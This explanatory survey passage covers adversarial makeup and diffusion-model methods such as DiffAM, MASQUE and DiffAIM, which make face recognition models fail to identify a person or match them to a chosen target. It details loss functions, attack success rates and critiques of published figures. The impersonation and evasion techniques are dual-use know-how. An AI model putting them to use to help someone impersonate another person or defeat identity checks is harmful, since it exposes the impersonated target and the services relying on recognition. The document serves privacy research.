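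The program first has to find a code that reproduces the user's photograph. An encoder gives an approximate code, but the face that code produces can look like someone else. In one example, Face++ scored the match between the reconstruction and the original at only 62.4. CLIP2Protect therefore keeps the code fixed and adjusts StyleGAN2 until it reproduces the photograph closely. This raised the score in that example to 99.0.

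It then changes the code over 50 steps to reduce this loss:

L = L_adv + 0.5 L_text + 0.01 L_latent

For a recognition model f, an edited face p, the original x and a target t, the first term is:

L_adv = cos(f(p), f(x)) − cos(f(p), f(t))

Reducing this loss moves the face away from its owner and towards the target, so it combines dodging with impersonation. AMT-GAN's attack loss includes only the target.

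L_text uses CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into embeddings that can be compared. The loss is lowest when the difference between the embeddings of the original and edited pictures points in the same direction as the difference between those of "face" and "red lipstick". It compares differences because moving the whole picture towards the embedding of "red lipstick" could change much more than the lips. L_latent keeps the code close to its starting point. The program changes the later parts of the code, which control finer details such as makeup, and leaves the early parts alone because they control pose and face shape.

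In *Makeup-Guided Facial Privacy Protection via Untrained Neural Network Priors*, Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar (2024) report that CLIP2Protect had an average success rate of about 65%, 50.2 percentage points higher than Adv-Makeup's, and a better FID (26.6) than AMT-GAN. They developed CLIP2Protect themselves, but they criticise it because a short description may not capture a complex style as well as a photograph, and because the program inherits any bias in the faces used to train StyleGAN.

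### Makeup on a 3D face

Lyu and colleagues kept the reference photograph and tried to improve how the program copies makeup from it. Their method, 3DAM-GAN, is meant for references in which the face is turned away or a hand or shadow covers part of the makeup.

The program fits a 3D model to each face and unwraps the skin colours into a flat map called a UV texture. The left eye is always in the same place on this map, whatever the pose in the photograph. The program transfers the makeup from the reference's map to the user's and wraps the result around the user's 3D face. If part of the reference face is hidden, the program uses the matching part from the other side, since makeup is usually symmetrical.

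The loss combines terms for realism, makeup colours in the picture and on the flat map, similarity to the original face, and closeness to the target in the surrogates' embeddings. The last of these, the attack term, has a weight of 10, while the realism and makeup colour terms for the picture each have a weight of 1.

Lyu and colleagues tested the method at two false-accept rates (FARs). On CelebA-HQ, impersonation succeeded in 67.0% of attempts at a nominal FAR of 1%, averaged over four models, but in only 36.1% at 0.1%. The success rate for dodging, which a stricter threshold makes easier, rose from 67.1% to 86.2%.

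The paper's figures for older methods are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Three papers tested Adv-Makeup against IRSE50 on photographs from the same makeup dataset, at the same nominal FAR of 1%. The attack's success rate was 59.1% in Yin and colleagues' tests, 29.6% in Hu and colleagues' and 87.1% in Lyu and colleagues'. The choice of targets probably accounts for much of the difference. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, 26.6% of the unaltered faces already matched the target, compared with 2.7% in Hu and colleagues'. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the match rate for unaltered photographs.

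Lyu and colleagues also printed protected pictures and photographed the prints, using five pairs of images. The similarity to another photograph of the same person fell below the 1% FAR threshold on three of the four models. On the fourth, IRSE50, it averaged 0.34, above the threshold of 0.241, so the model would still usually have recognised the person. Some of the effect therefore survives printing and photography, but the test didn't involve makeup on skin.

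The pictures had an FID of 26.8, compared with 28.2 for AMT-GAN in the same tests. Pictures of women still looked better than those of men because of the training data. Lyu and colleagues also concede that the approach may not suit people who don't want to appear in makeup, including many men in some cultures.

### A network without makeup training

Shamshad and colleagues' 2024 method avoids the unbalanced makeup datasets. It starts with random parameters in the decoder, the part of the network that produces the picture, and adjusts them for one photograph of the user and one reference photograph. This can work because the structure of such a network favours image-like patterns over noise even before training. The method still depends indirectly on training data, because it analyses the two photographs with other networks trained on ordinary images.

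To keep lipstick off the cheeks, the program matches lips with lips, eyes with eyes and skin with skin. Its loss has three parts:

L = λ₁ L_structure + λ₂ L_makeup + λ₃ L_adv

L_structure compares how the parts of the face relate to one another before and after the change, so that people can still recognise the user. L_makeup compares the colours of each region and the overall tone with those of the reference. L_adv is the same as in CLIP2Protect.

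The method's average success rate was 62.3%, slightly below CLIP2Protect's, with an FID of 29.8. In a test against MobileFace, it succeeded with 80.2% of men's faces and 81.7% of women's, compared with 51.1% and 72.2% for AMT-GAN. Removing the makeup training data may have closed the gap between men and women, but the two methods differ in many other ways. CLIP2Protect, which also uses no makeup training data, had a success rate 1.09 times as high for women as for men, so bias in its generator seems to have had only a small effect in this test.

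Shamshad and colleagues also tested the makeup against a system that searches a gallery of about 500 people. The user's real identity was not the top result in 80.1% of searches and was missing from the top five in 57.8%. The chosen target came first in only 21.5%. The makeup was much better at hiding the user than at making the system return the chosen target.

The main practical drawback is time, because the program needs 450 rounds of adjustment for every new photograph. For video, it can start each frame with the parameters from the previous one, which cuts the number of rounds to about a tenth. The user still has to supply a reference photograph.

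### What was left for diffusion models to fix

The rates below are for impersonation on CelebA-HQ at a nominal FAR of 1%. They are easier to compare than most because the papers they come from used the same target people. In each column, the other three models served as surrogates.

| Method | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 7.3% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 12.7% |
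| TIP-IM (noise) | 54.4% | 37.2% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Adv-Makeup | 22.0% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 22.0% |
| AMT-GAN | 77.0% | 35.1% | 16.6% | 50.7% |
| CLIP2Protect | 81.1% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 75.3% |
| Untrained network | 78.3% | 41.3% | 40.9% | 69.3% |

Transferability was still weak in 2024. Even the best method failed in more than half of its attempts against IR152 and FaceNet. The better results against IRSE50 and MobileFace may partly reflect similarities between those two models. Lyu and colleagues took both from the same software library, and the other two from separate libraries. If the other papers did the same, makeup tested on IRSE50 had been optimized against a closely related model. The surrogates may not include a model that similar to a commercial system.

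The second fault was artefacts, such as the edges Adv-Makeup left around the eyes and the features AMT-GAN sometimes misaligned. *MASQUE*, a later diffusion method, confines the makeup to chosen areas to avoid unwanted changes elsewhere in the image. A better image generator should reduce artefacts, but it's less clear why it would improve transferability, since the attacker still has to guess how an unseen model works.

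Researchers disagree about whether dependence on a reference photograph is a fault. *MASQUE* treats it as one and uses text prompts instead. *DiffAM* (2024), another diffusion method, copies makeup from a reference because text leaves too much uncertainty about the result. Shamshad and colleagues had also moved from the text prompts of CLIP2Protect back to photographs.

Work on GANs also continued after diffusion methods appeared. In *Recoverable Facial Identity Protection via Adaptive Makeup Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) try to improve the generated images by choosing a suitable photograph as both the makeup reference and the target identity. Their program can also restore a protected photograph so that authorised systems can recognise the person.

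## How does a diffusion model produce adversarial makeup?

A program can add makeup to a photograph by turning the photograph partly into noise, then having a diffusion model rebuild it with slight changes. The attacker tries to control these changes so that the rebuilt face appears to wear makeup and a recognition model identifies it as someone else.

### From a photograph to noise and back

In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), a photograph x₀ becomes noisier over 1,000 steps. At step t it looks like this:

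x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε is random noise, drawn separately for every pixel, and α_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With the settings that Ho and colleagues used, the two multipliers are:

| Step | Multiplier of the photograph, √α_t | Multiplier of the noise, √(1 − α_t) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
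| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

At step 60 the picture is grainy but the face is still clear. By step 1,000 practically nothing of it remains.

To train the network, a program mixes a photograph with noise according to this equation and gives the network only the mixture and the step number. The network ε_θ predicts the noise, and training adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the squared error:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

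A prediction of the noise also gives an estimate of the photograph, because the first equation can be rearranged:

f(x_t, t) = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t

For example, at step 60, noise of −1 turns a pixel with a brightness of 0.5 (on the models' scale of −1 to 1) into 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.20 = 0.29. If the network predicts noise of −0.9, its estimate of the original pixel is (0.29 + 0.18) / 0.98 = 0.48, close to the true 0.5. At step 1,000, the same prediction error would put the estimate off by about 16, so a model that starts from pure noise has to remove it gradually.

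Ho and colleagues' method adds a little fresh noise at each step on the way back, so the same starting point leads to a different picture each time. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed this randomness. Their method, DDIM, goes back one step with this equation:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · f(x_t, t) + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

DDIM mixes the predicted noise back into the estimated photograph, in the slightly smaller amount that belongs at step t − 1. A given x_t therefore always leads to the same picture. DDIM can also skip steps, and Song and colleagues found that it produced good pictures 10 to 50 times faster than the older method.

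DDIM inversion runs the process the other way, from photograph to noise:

x_{t+1} = √α_{t+1} · f(x_t, t) + √(1 − α_{t+1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

The network predicts the noise to add to this photograph instead of drawing it at random, so the resulting noisy picture, or latent, contains almost everything the model needs to rebuild the photograph.

The reconstruction is not exact. To reverse a step perfectly, the program would need the network's prediction for x_{t+1}, which it hasn't calculated yet, so it uses the prediction for x_t instead. As *FreeInv* (2025) explains, the two predictions differ slightly, so the path back drifts away from the path out. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the recovered noise also differs slightly in its statistics from true random noise. Both problems matter less if the program stops after a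 few dozen steps instead of continuing to pure noise.

### Three places to attack

An attacker can leave the model unchanged and alter the latent before the model rebuilds the picture. A program searches for a nearby latent that produces a face that the surrogate models wrongly match to the target.

Another option is guidance, which corrects the picture during denoising. At each step, the program estimates the finished photograph, shows it to the surrogates and calculates how to change the latent to reduce the attack loss L_adv:

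x_{t−1} ← x_{t−1} − s · ∇L_adv(f(x_t, t))

The gradient ∇L_adv is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and s is the size of the correction. SAP-DIFF generates its face masks in a similar way.

The attacker can also train the model further to change its weights, θ. In *DiffusionCLIP*, Kim, Kwon and Ye (2021) developed this approach for ordinary photo editing. They invert a set of photographs, then fine-tune the model until it rebuilds them with the desired change, such as a tan or an angry expression. They found that this worked better than changing the latent and took one to seven minutes on a single graphics card. But they weren't trying to fool a recognition model, so their comparison may not hold for attacks.

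A fine-tuned model can edit new photographs without a new search, whereas the other two approaches need one for every picture. But fine-tuning can damage the model. An unaltered model tends to produce plausible faces because it has learned from real ones. Once the attacker changes its weights, they have to rely on the loss function to keep the faces plausible.

### An early attack without makeup

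Liu, Lau and Chellappa (2023) believed they were the first to generate adversarial attacks with a diffusion model. Their program, *DiffProtect*, alters a face without adding makeup. It splits a photograph into a short code z, which describes features such as expression and face shape, and a latent that holds the remaining detail. It then adjusts z over 50 rounds, keeping the latent and the model fixed, to bring the face closer to the target in the surrogates' embeddings. No number in z may change by more than 0.03.

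On CelebA-HQ, DiffProtect succeeded in 72.2% of impersonation attempts, averaged over three recognition models, compared with 51.9% for AMT-GAN in the same tests. Its FID was also better, at 27.6 against 31.1. It took about 36 seconds per picture, and a faster version took half as long but succeeded less often.

The altered faces have slightly different expressions, and some have a face shape closer to the target's. Liu and colleagues asked online workers to rate from 1 to 10 how likely it was that the original and altered pictures showed the same person. The average was 7.0 at the limit of 0.03, 8.9 at 0.005 and 4.7 at 0.1. A stronger attack therefore also makes people less sure whom they are looking at, a drawback for someone posting pictures for friends. An extra loss that preserves the outlines of the face reduced the changes, but success against IRSE50 then fell from 78.4% to 67.7%.

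Makeup could avoid some of this, because people are used to recognising their friends with and without it.

### DiffAM learns makeup by removing it

Yuhao Sun, Lingyun Yu and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China presented *DiffAM* at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. Like AMT-GAN, DiffAM transfers makeup from a reference photograph to a face so that face recognition systems mistake the face for a chosen target's, but it does so by fine-tuning a diffusion model, as DiffusionCLIP does.

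The program has to separate the makeup in the reference photograph from the face wearing it, so Sun and colleagues first remove the makeup from the image. Because a face can wear many kinds of makeup but has only one bare version, "face without makeup" is a much less ambiguous instruction than a description of a particular style. The difference between the original image and the bare version then shows what the makeup adds.

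Both stages measure such differences with CLIP, as CLIP2Protect does. According to *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (2022), CLIP learned from more than 400 million pairs of pictures and texts. One encoder turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers, another does the same for each text, and training brought the lists for matching pairs close together.

The simplest way to edit with CLIP would be to move the picture's embedding towards that of the text. But this often leads to meaningless changes in individual pixels that fool CLIP, much as adversarial noise fools a recognition model. A directional loss makes this less likely by comparing changes. If ΔI is the change in the picture's embedding and ΔW is the wanted change, the loss is:

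L = 1 − (ΔI · ΔW) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔW‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two changes. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the wanted change was (1, 0), and an edit moved the picture's embedding by (0.6, 0.8). Both changes have length 1, so the cosine is just their dot product, 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and the loss is 0.4. The edit moved the embedding 0.6 in the wanted direction, but also 0.8 in an unwanted one, perhaps by changing the hair or the background. Halving the unwanted part gives (0.6, 0.4), which raises the cosine to 0.83 and lowers the loss to 0.17.

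The directional loss doesn't depend on the size of the change. An edit of (0.06, 0.08) has the same loss of 0.4 as one of (0.6, 0.8), although it is ten times smaller. So the loss can specify the kind of makeup but not its strength.

For makeup removal, the desired change is the difference between the text embeddings of "face with makeup" and "face without makeup". Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on 200 photographs from the Makeup Transfer (MT) dataset, which has 2,719 pictures of faces with makeup and 1,115 of faces without it. Two further losses keep the person recognisable and the picture similar to the original. In the example results, the lipstick and eye shadow are visibly gone.

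Suppose y is the reference photograph, ŷ is the same face after makeup removal, and E is CLIP's image encoder. The direction from a bare face to a made-up one is then:

ΔI_ref = E(y) − E(ŷ)

The second stage no longer uses text, only pictures. *DiffAM*'s code includes five ready-made pairs of faces with and without makeup, so a user who wants one of those styles can skip the removal stage.

### Adding makeup and fooling the surrogates

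The second stage fine-tunes another diffusion model on 200 photographs from CelebA-HQ. For a user's photograph x and its edited version x′, the change in the embedding should point in the same direction as ΔI_ref:

L_dir = 1 − cos(E(x′) − E(x), ΔI_ref)

A colour loss controls the strength:

L_px = ‖x′ − HM(x′, y)‖

HM (histogram matching) recolours the pixels of x′ in each of three regions of the face so that each colour makes up the same share of the region as it does in the reference. If a fifth of the pixels on the reference's lips are dark red, a fifth of those on the user's lips become dark red. The loss measures how much the edited picture differs from this recoloured version.

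The attack loss is the average cosine distance to a photograph x* of the target person, over K surrogate models m_k:

L_adv = (1/K) · Σ [1 − cos(m_k(x′), m_k(x*))]

Sun and colleagues used three surrogates. If the edited face has similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the target, the average is 0.4 and the loss is 0.6. Similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 give the same loss, although that makeup fools one surrogate well and the others hardly at all. Averaging therefore encourages makeup that works on several models but doesn't require it. Unlike CLIP2Protect's attack loss, this loss doesn't directly penalize similarity to the original face.

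A preservation loss limits the changes to the rest of the photograph:

L_vis = LPIPS(x′, x) + λ_ℓ1 · ‖x′ − x‖

The program also preserves the photograph by adding very little noise. A diffusion model forms the layout and shape of a face in the early, noisy steps and adds fine details such as makeup near the end. DiffAM therefore inverts the photograph only to step 60, in 20 jumps, and rebuilds it in 6. If it uses the same noise settings as Ho and colleagues, the latent is 0.98 times the photograph plus 0.20 times the noise. Kim and colleagues recommended inverting to between steps 300 and 600 for general editing, and DiffAM's code inverts to step 300 to remove makeup.

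The full objective combines all of these losses:

L = λ_MT · (λ_dir · L_dir + λ_px · L_px) + λ_adv · L_adv + λ_vis · L_vis

| Weight | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|
| λ_MT | The result resembles the reference makeup more closely, at the expense of the attack and the original photograph |
| λ_dir | The overall style and placement of the makeup matter more |
| λ_px | The exact colours and their intensity matter more |
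| λ_adv | The surrogates find the face more similar to the target |
| λ_vis | The picture stays closer to the original, with less makeup and a weaker attack |
| λ_ℓ1 | Within L_vis, differences between individual pixels count for more relative to perceived differences |

The paper gives no values for these weights, although they determine which picture scores better. Suppose picture A has a makeup loss of 0.3, an attack loss of 0.6 and a preservation loss of 0.1, while picture B has 0.4, 0.4 and 0.15. If λ_MT, λ_adv and λ_vis are all 1, the totals are 1.00 for A and 0.95 for B, so B, the stronger attack, scores better because its total is lower. Raising λ_vis to 3 changes the totals to 1.20 for A and 1.25 for B, so A scores better.

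The objective includes both the target and the reference makeup, so the program needs fine-tuning again for every new pair, whereas AMT-GAN needs retraining only for a new target.

### How strong is the attack?

Sun and colleagues tested DiffAM on 1,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ and 332 from LADN, another makeup dataset. They divided each set into four groups with a different target person. The tests used other photographs of the targets than the fine-tuning did, so copying details of a single picture wouldn't have been enough. As in the earlier GAN tests, three models served as surrogates for the fourth, at a nominal FAR of 1%. The results are averages over five reference makeups:

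| Attacked model | CLIP2Protect, CelebA-HQ | DiffAM, CelebA-HQ | CLIP2Protect, LADN | DiffAM, LADN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 81.1% | 92.0% | 91.6% | 95.7% |
| IR152 | 48.4% | 63.1% | 53.3% | 66.8% |
| FaceNet | 41.7% | 64.7% | 47.9% | 65.4% |
| MobileFace | 75.3% | 83.4% | 79.9% | 92.0% |
| Average | 61.6% | 75.8% | 68.2% | 80.0% |

AMT-GAN averaged 44.9% on CelebA-HQ and 60.8% on LADN. DiffAM averaged 77.9% across both datasets, 13 percentage points higher than CLIP2Protect and 25 points higher than AMT-GAN.

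On CelebA-HQ, DiffAM improved on CLIP2Protect most against FaceNet (by 23 points) and IR152 (by 15 points). This is encouraging because earlier makeup transferred worst to those two models. If DiffAM had only exploited the similarity between IRSE50 and MobileFace, its gains should have been largest against that pair, though CLIP2Protect's high success rates there left less room for improvement.

Average success in these tests varied only from 76.0% to 79.1% across five reference makeup styles. But when Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the published code in 2026, they got a success rate of only 31.6% on CelebA-HQ and found much larger differences between styles.

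The commercial tests used 100 photographs from each dataset. DiffAM's average confidence scores were about 70 on Face++ and 50 on Aliyun, and on Tencent's service they were 48.3 for CelebA-HQ and 38.6 for LADN. Sun and colleagues point out that these were the highest scores of any method they tested. But if Face++ and Aliyun still recommended thresholds of about 69, the average score was just high enough to match the target on Face++ and well short on Aliyun. *DiffAM* prints example pictures from several methods with their scores, and none scored above 54 on Aliyun. DiffAM's average there was slightly lower than the 53.5 that Hu and colleagues had measured for AMT-GAN, although on different photographs.

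### How realistic is the makeup?

Sun and colleagues' image-quality scores include versions of DiffAM with a deeper inversion or without the directional loss.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Makeup | 4.2 | 34.5 | 0.985 |
| AMT-GAN | 34.4 | 19.5 | 0.787 |
| CLIP2Protect | 37.1 | 19.4 | 0.603 |
| DiffAM | 26.1 | 20.5 | 0.886 |
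| DiffAM, inverted to step 100 | 32.5 | 19.9 | 0.874 |
| DiffAM, inverted to step 200 | 47.3 | 18.7 | 0.837 |
| DiffAM without the directional loss | 33.7 | 19.3 | 0.865 |

DiffAM scores better than both GANs that add makeup to the whole face. Its clearest advantage is in SSIM, which suggests that it preserves the structure of the photograph well. The difference in PSNR is small, corresponding to typical pixel changes of about 24 levels out of 255 for DiffAM and 27 for AMT-GAN.

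DiffAM's FID advantage is less certain. CLIP2Protect scored 37.1 in this comparison, but the CLIP2Protect paper reported 26.6, almost the same as DiffAM's 26.1. The two papers may have used different photographs or prompts.

Diffusion alone also doesn't guarantee a realistic result. When the inversion ran to step 200, DiffAM had a worse FID than both of these GANs, and the example pictures show altered facial features. Much of its realism therefore comes from leaving most of the photograph intact. The directional loss matters too, since without it DiffAM's FID was only 0.7 better than AMT-GAN's, and the pictures had visible makeup artefacts. A GAN could use the same kind of loss, and CLIP2Protect already does, with text instead of a pair of pictures.

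Sun and colleagues didn't report success rates for the versions with deeper inversion. Deeper inversion lets the model change the face more, so it might have made the attack stronger but the images less realistic. Without those rates, we can't tell how much attack strength DiffAM lost by stopping at step 60.

The evidence that people would find the makeup natural consists mainly of example pictures. In Sun and colleagues' examples, DiffAM copies lipstick and eye shadow accurately, and it also works on men's faces, which had been difficult for earlier programs. *DiffAttack* (2026), which presents a rival method, criticises one DiffAM picture for heavy, saturated purple tones that look highly artificial. This criticism comes from competitors with an interest in finding fault, and a reference photograph with heavy purple makeup should produce heavy purple makeup. Still, it shows why accurate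 transfer and a natural appearance are different goals, since DiffAM can faithfully copy a style that would look odd on the user.

### How much of the gain comes from diffusion?

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the two kinds of generator. They rebuilt DiffProtect with a GAN that can also encode and edit photographs, and ran the same attack for 10 rounds with both versions. On CelebA-HQ, the diffusion version fooled the three recognition models in an average of 53.4% of attempts, compared with 30.2% for the GAN version. On FFHQ, a more varied set of portraits, the rates were 34.5% and 20.8%.

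This is good evidence that the generator matters, but the comparison may not have been even. The code could change by up to 0.1 in the GAN and 0.02 in the diffusion model. Since the two codes work differently, these limits don't show which version could change the face more. Liu and colleagues found that the diffusion images looked better, but they gave no image-quality scores for this test. If the diffusion version altered the faces more, that could explain part of its higher success rate.

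Nobody has reported a similar test for DiffAM. Its attack loss is essentially the same as AMT-GAN's, so the loss can't explain the 25-point gain. But the two methods differ in more than the generator. DiffAM fine-tunes its model for one makeup style at a time, while AMT-GAN handles any reference photograph with a single network. They also balance makeup against attack strength differently. To isolate the effect of diffusion, researchers would have to fine-tune a GAN for one target and one style with DiffAM's losses, then compare it with DiffAM at the same image quality.

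The logs from Parlayıcı and colleagues' run show that the diffusion makeup needs the surrogates to work. DiffAM's published code fine-tunes the model in four rounds. In the first three, the model learns to copy makeup without the attack loss, which optimises the makeup against the surrogate recognition models. The impersonation success rate against IRSE50 was 8%, 7% and 7% after those rounds, about the same as for unaltered photographs in Sun and colleagues' tests. It rose to 49% after the fourth round, which included the attack loss.

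A better generator could still plausibly help that optimisation. Noise can exploit quirks in how one model processes individual pixels. A generator that has learned to produce faces makes such noise harder to create and favours changes to visible features, which all recognition models have to use. Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they tested DiffPure, a defence that adds a little noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model. DiffProtect's pictures kept much more of their effect than those of the older methods. Limiting an attack to faces the generator can produce can also weaken it, and Liu and colleagues attribute the low success rates of some GAN methods to this limit, because those methods can't produce every useful face. Diffusion models cover a wider range of realistic faces, so the limit may weaken their attacks less.

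## How do newer diffusion methods control where the makeup goes?

*DiffAM* copies makeup from a reference photograph, needs about 37 minutes of fine-tuning for each new style or target, and can put makeup only on the skin, mouth and eyes. *MASQUE*, by Youngjin Kwon and Xiao Zhang, describes these limits and presents a program of the same name that tries to remove them. The user types a description such as "red lipstick" or "blue eyebrow", and the program identifies which part of the face to change. It takes about 90 seconds per photograph and needs no fine-tuning.

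Unlike methods that impersonate someone else, MASQUE only tries to keep the user from being recognized, so it needs no photograph of another person. Kwon and Zhang think impersonation is the wrong goal for privacy, because it doesn't guarantee that the user will go unrecognized and it lets the user choose an innocent person to be misidentified as.

### Keeping lipstick on the lips

MASQUE uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates pictures from text. Stable Diffusion compresses a photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent z, then adds and removes noise there instead of in the pixels. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt C and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

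ε = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + w · [ε_θ(z_t, C) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)]

A common value for w is 7.5. This makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but it also magnifies the small errors of DDIM inversion, so the rebuilt face can drift from the original.

Null-text inversion corrects this drift. The program inverts the photograph and records the latent at every step. As it denoises back to an image, it adjusts the numbers that represent the empty prompt until each step's result matches the recorded latent. The model can then rebuild the photograph almost perfectly, without changes to the network or the user's prompt.

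MASQUE then adds the makeup through cross-attention, where the network calculates a weight A_ij for how strongly each word j influences each location i in the picture. MASQUE runs the model with two prompts side by side, such as "a face" and "a face with red lipstick". Words in both prompts keep their weights from the first run, which preserves the layout of the face, and the new words get theirs from the second run.

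To find the right region, a language model compares the prompt with a list of facial regions and picks the closest. The program draws a mask M over it, with a 1 for each location inside and a 0 for each location outside. It then adjusts the latent to reduce this loss:

L_edit = (1 − r)²

Here r is the new words' share of the attention, averaged over the mask. If the new words have a weight of 0.2 at a location on the lips and the shared words have 0.6, the new words' share is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the average share is also 0.25, the loss is (1 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.56. Raising the new words' weight to 0.6 increases their share to 0.5 and lowers the loss to 0.25.

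This loss draws the lipstick to the lips but doesn't keep it off the chin. MASQUE therefore also overwrites everything outside the mask at each denoising step:

z_edit ← M · z_edit + (1 − M) · z_rec

z_rec is the latent from the run that only rebuilds the photograph. In Kwon and Zhang's tests, the area outside the mask had an LPIPS of 0.290, compared with 0.410 for DiffAM and 0.316 for AMT-GAN. That was the best result, but a perfect copy would score 0, so compressing and rebuilding the photograph probably changes it slightly everywhere.

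### Dodging with a second photograph of the user

A program could try to hide a face by making the edited photograph less similar to the original. Kwon and Zhang argue that this works badly, because the diffusion model is trying to rebuild that same original. Their alternative, pairwise adversarial guidance, uses a guide, which is a second photograph x̃ of the same person. In the later denoising steps, MASQUE adjusts the latent to reduce this loss:

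L_adv = λ_cos · cos(f(x′), f(x̃)) + λ_LPIPS · LPIPS(x′, x)

x is the original, x′ is the edited photograph and f is a surrogate model. The first term falls as f's similarity score between x′ and the guide drops, and the second keeps x′ looking like the original. The guide stands in for the picture a tracker already has, usually a different photograph of the user. The program also applies the mask after these adjustments, so the attack can't spread beyond the chosen region.

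The tests used 100 people from each of two datasets, CelebA-HQ and VGG-Face2-HQ, with three photographs of each person: one to protect, one as the guide and one for the recognition system's gallery. As in the DiffAM tests, three models served as surrogates for the fourth. The prompts were "red lipstick", "blue eyebrow" and "pink eyeshadow". A program succeeded in the identification test if the person was no longer the top result, and in the verification test if the protected photograph no longer matched the person's gallery photograph.

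| Method | Identification | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| CLIP2Protect, impersonation version | 29.9% | 18.9% |
| AMT-GAN | 39.0% | 32.1% |
| CLIP2Protect, dodging version | 46.7% | 34.3% |
| DiffAM | 58.9% | 48.8% |
| TIP-IM (noise) | 66.4% | 49.6% |
| MASQUE without a guide | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| MASQUE with one guide | 85.5% | 84.9% |

The individual results behind the 85.5% have an average of 86.7%, and a workshop version of *MASQUE* reported 90% for identification and 87% for verification. These discrepancies are small compared with MASQUE's lead. Not every success was due to the makeup, since the models already failed on some unaltered photographs. Assuming the makeup never helped a model recognise someone, it hid the user in about 82% of the identifications and 83% of the verifications that would otherwise have succeeded.

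FaceNet was the hardest model to fool, as in many of the earlier tests. MASQUE dodged identification by FaceNet in 77.7% of attempts on CelebA-HQ and 61.0% on VGG-Face2-HQ. On the commercial services Face++ and Luxand, MASQUE's pictures had lower similarity scores than any other method's, but Kwon and Zhang don't say how many fell below the services' thresholds.

The guide helped more in some tests than in others. On CelebA-HQ, one guide raised the attack's success rate against FaceNet identification from 61.3% to 77.7%. But in a test with 100 other people from the same dataset, one guide raised the rate only from 66% to 67%, and ten guides raised it to 76%. In a red lipstick test, the attack succeeded in 57% of attempts when the guide was a mirrored copy of the original, compared with 56% for the unmirrored original and 72% for a separate photograph.

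The guide also hardly affected image quality. In the lipstick test, PSNR was 25.7 with it and 25.8 without it, so there was little sign of the damage that Kwon and Zhang expected the comparison with the original photograph to cause. Overall, MASQUE had a PSNR of 25.8 and an SSIM of 0.856, compared with 18.3 and 0.769 for DiffAM.

### What a smaller area costs

Confining makeup to the lips gives up much of the area that makes full-face makeup useful for an attack. If the lips cover 3% of a 112 by 112 pixel crop, they contain about 376 pixels. In the simple linear model, every one of those pixels would have to change by the full range from black to white, an amplitude of 1, to change the score as much as makeup over half the crop can at an amplitude of 0.06.

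Red lipstick nevertheless worked well on the photographs from CelebA-HQ, preventing identification in 71% of attempts against FaceNet and in 94% to 100% against the other three models. One likely reason is that the program can adjust each location in the latent separately, so the lips may contain fine variations in colour, or a slightly different shape, that a brush wouldn't reproduce.

A test with DiffAM's makeup remover raises further doubt about how much of the effect comes from the visible lipstick. After Kwon and Zhang ran the protected pictures through the remover, three of the models still failed to identify the user in 91% to 95% of attempts, and FaceNet's failure rate rose from 71% to 85%. The remover may leave the adversarial changes in place, or it may disturb the face itself. Running unaltered photographs through it would help distinguish these explanations, but the published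 results don't include that test.

Covering more of the face seems to improve protection. In Kwon and Zhang's example pictures, the similarity score falls as the user adds makeup to more regions. Among styles ranging from "tanned skin" to "clown makeup", those that cover more of the face also protect better. Making a colour more "vivid" changes the look but has little effect on the score. Kwon and Zhang don't give separate success rates for different regions in their main results, so the examples can't show how much protection a user gains by adding eye shadow to lipstick.

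### From makeup to altered faces

Four other diffusion methods from 2025 and 2026 alter the whole face, or even the whole picture, and don't depend on makeup. All four are for impersonation. The table compares them with DiffAM, using results from the same papers at a nominal FAR of 1%. Each figure is an average over four recognition models and two datasets.

| Program | Area the attack can change | Success rate | DiffAM's rate in the same tests | Result |
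|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAIM | Whole picture, in the last fifth of denoising | 86.1% | 77.9% | Altered face |
| Adv-TGD | Face, within a mask | 85.9% | 74.5% | Altered face |
| DiffAttack | Whole picture | 84.9% | 74.5% | Altered face |
| Flux-Guard | Whole picture, after a masked edit | 81.1% | 73.1% | Altered face, with makeup if requested |

DiffAIM (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection*) inverts the photograph, then guides the last 20 of 100 denoising steps. At each of those steps, it corrects the latent 10 times to bring the face closer to the target. Another loss keeps the structure of the face similar. Starting the guidance earlier made the attack stronger but produced visible artefacts.

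DiffAIM also gives more weight to surrogates that it hasn't yet fooled. If s_i is the similarity to the target according to surrogate i, the weight is:

w_i = e^(1 − s_i) / Σ e^(1 − s_k)

With similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights are 0.19, 0.38 and 0.42. The first surrogate therefore counts for less than the other two, whereas DiffAM's plain average would weight all three equally.

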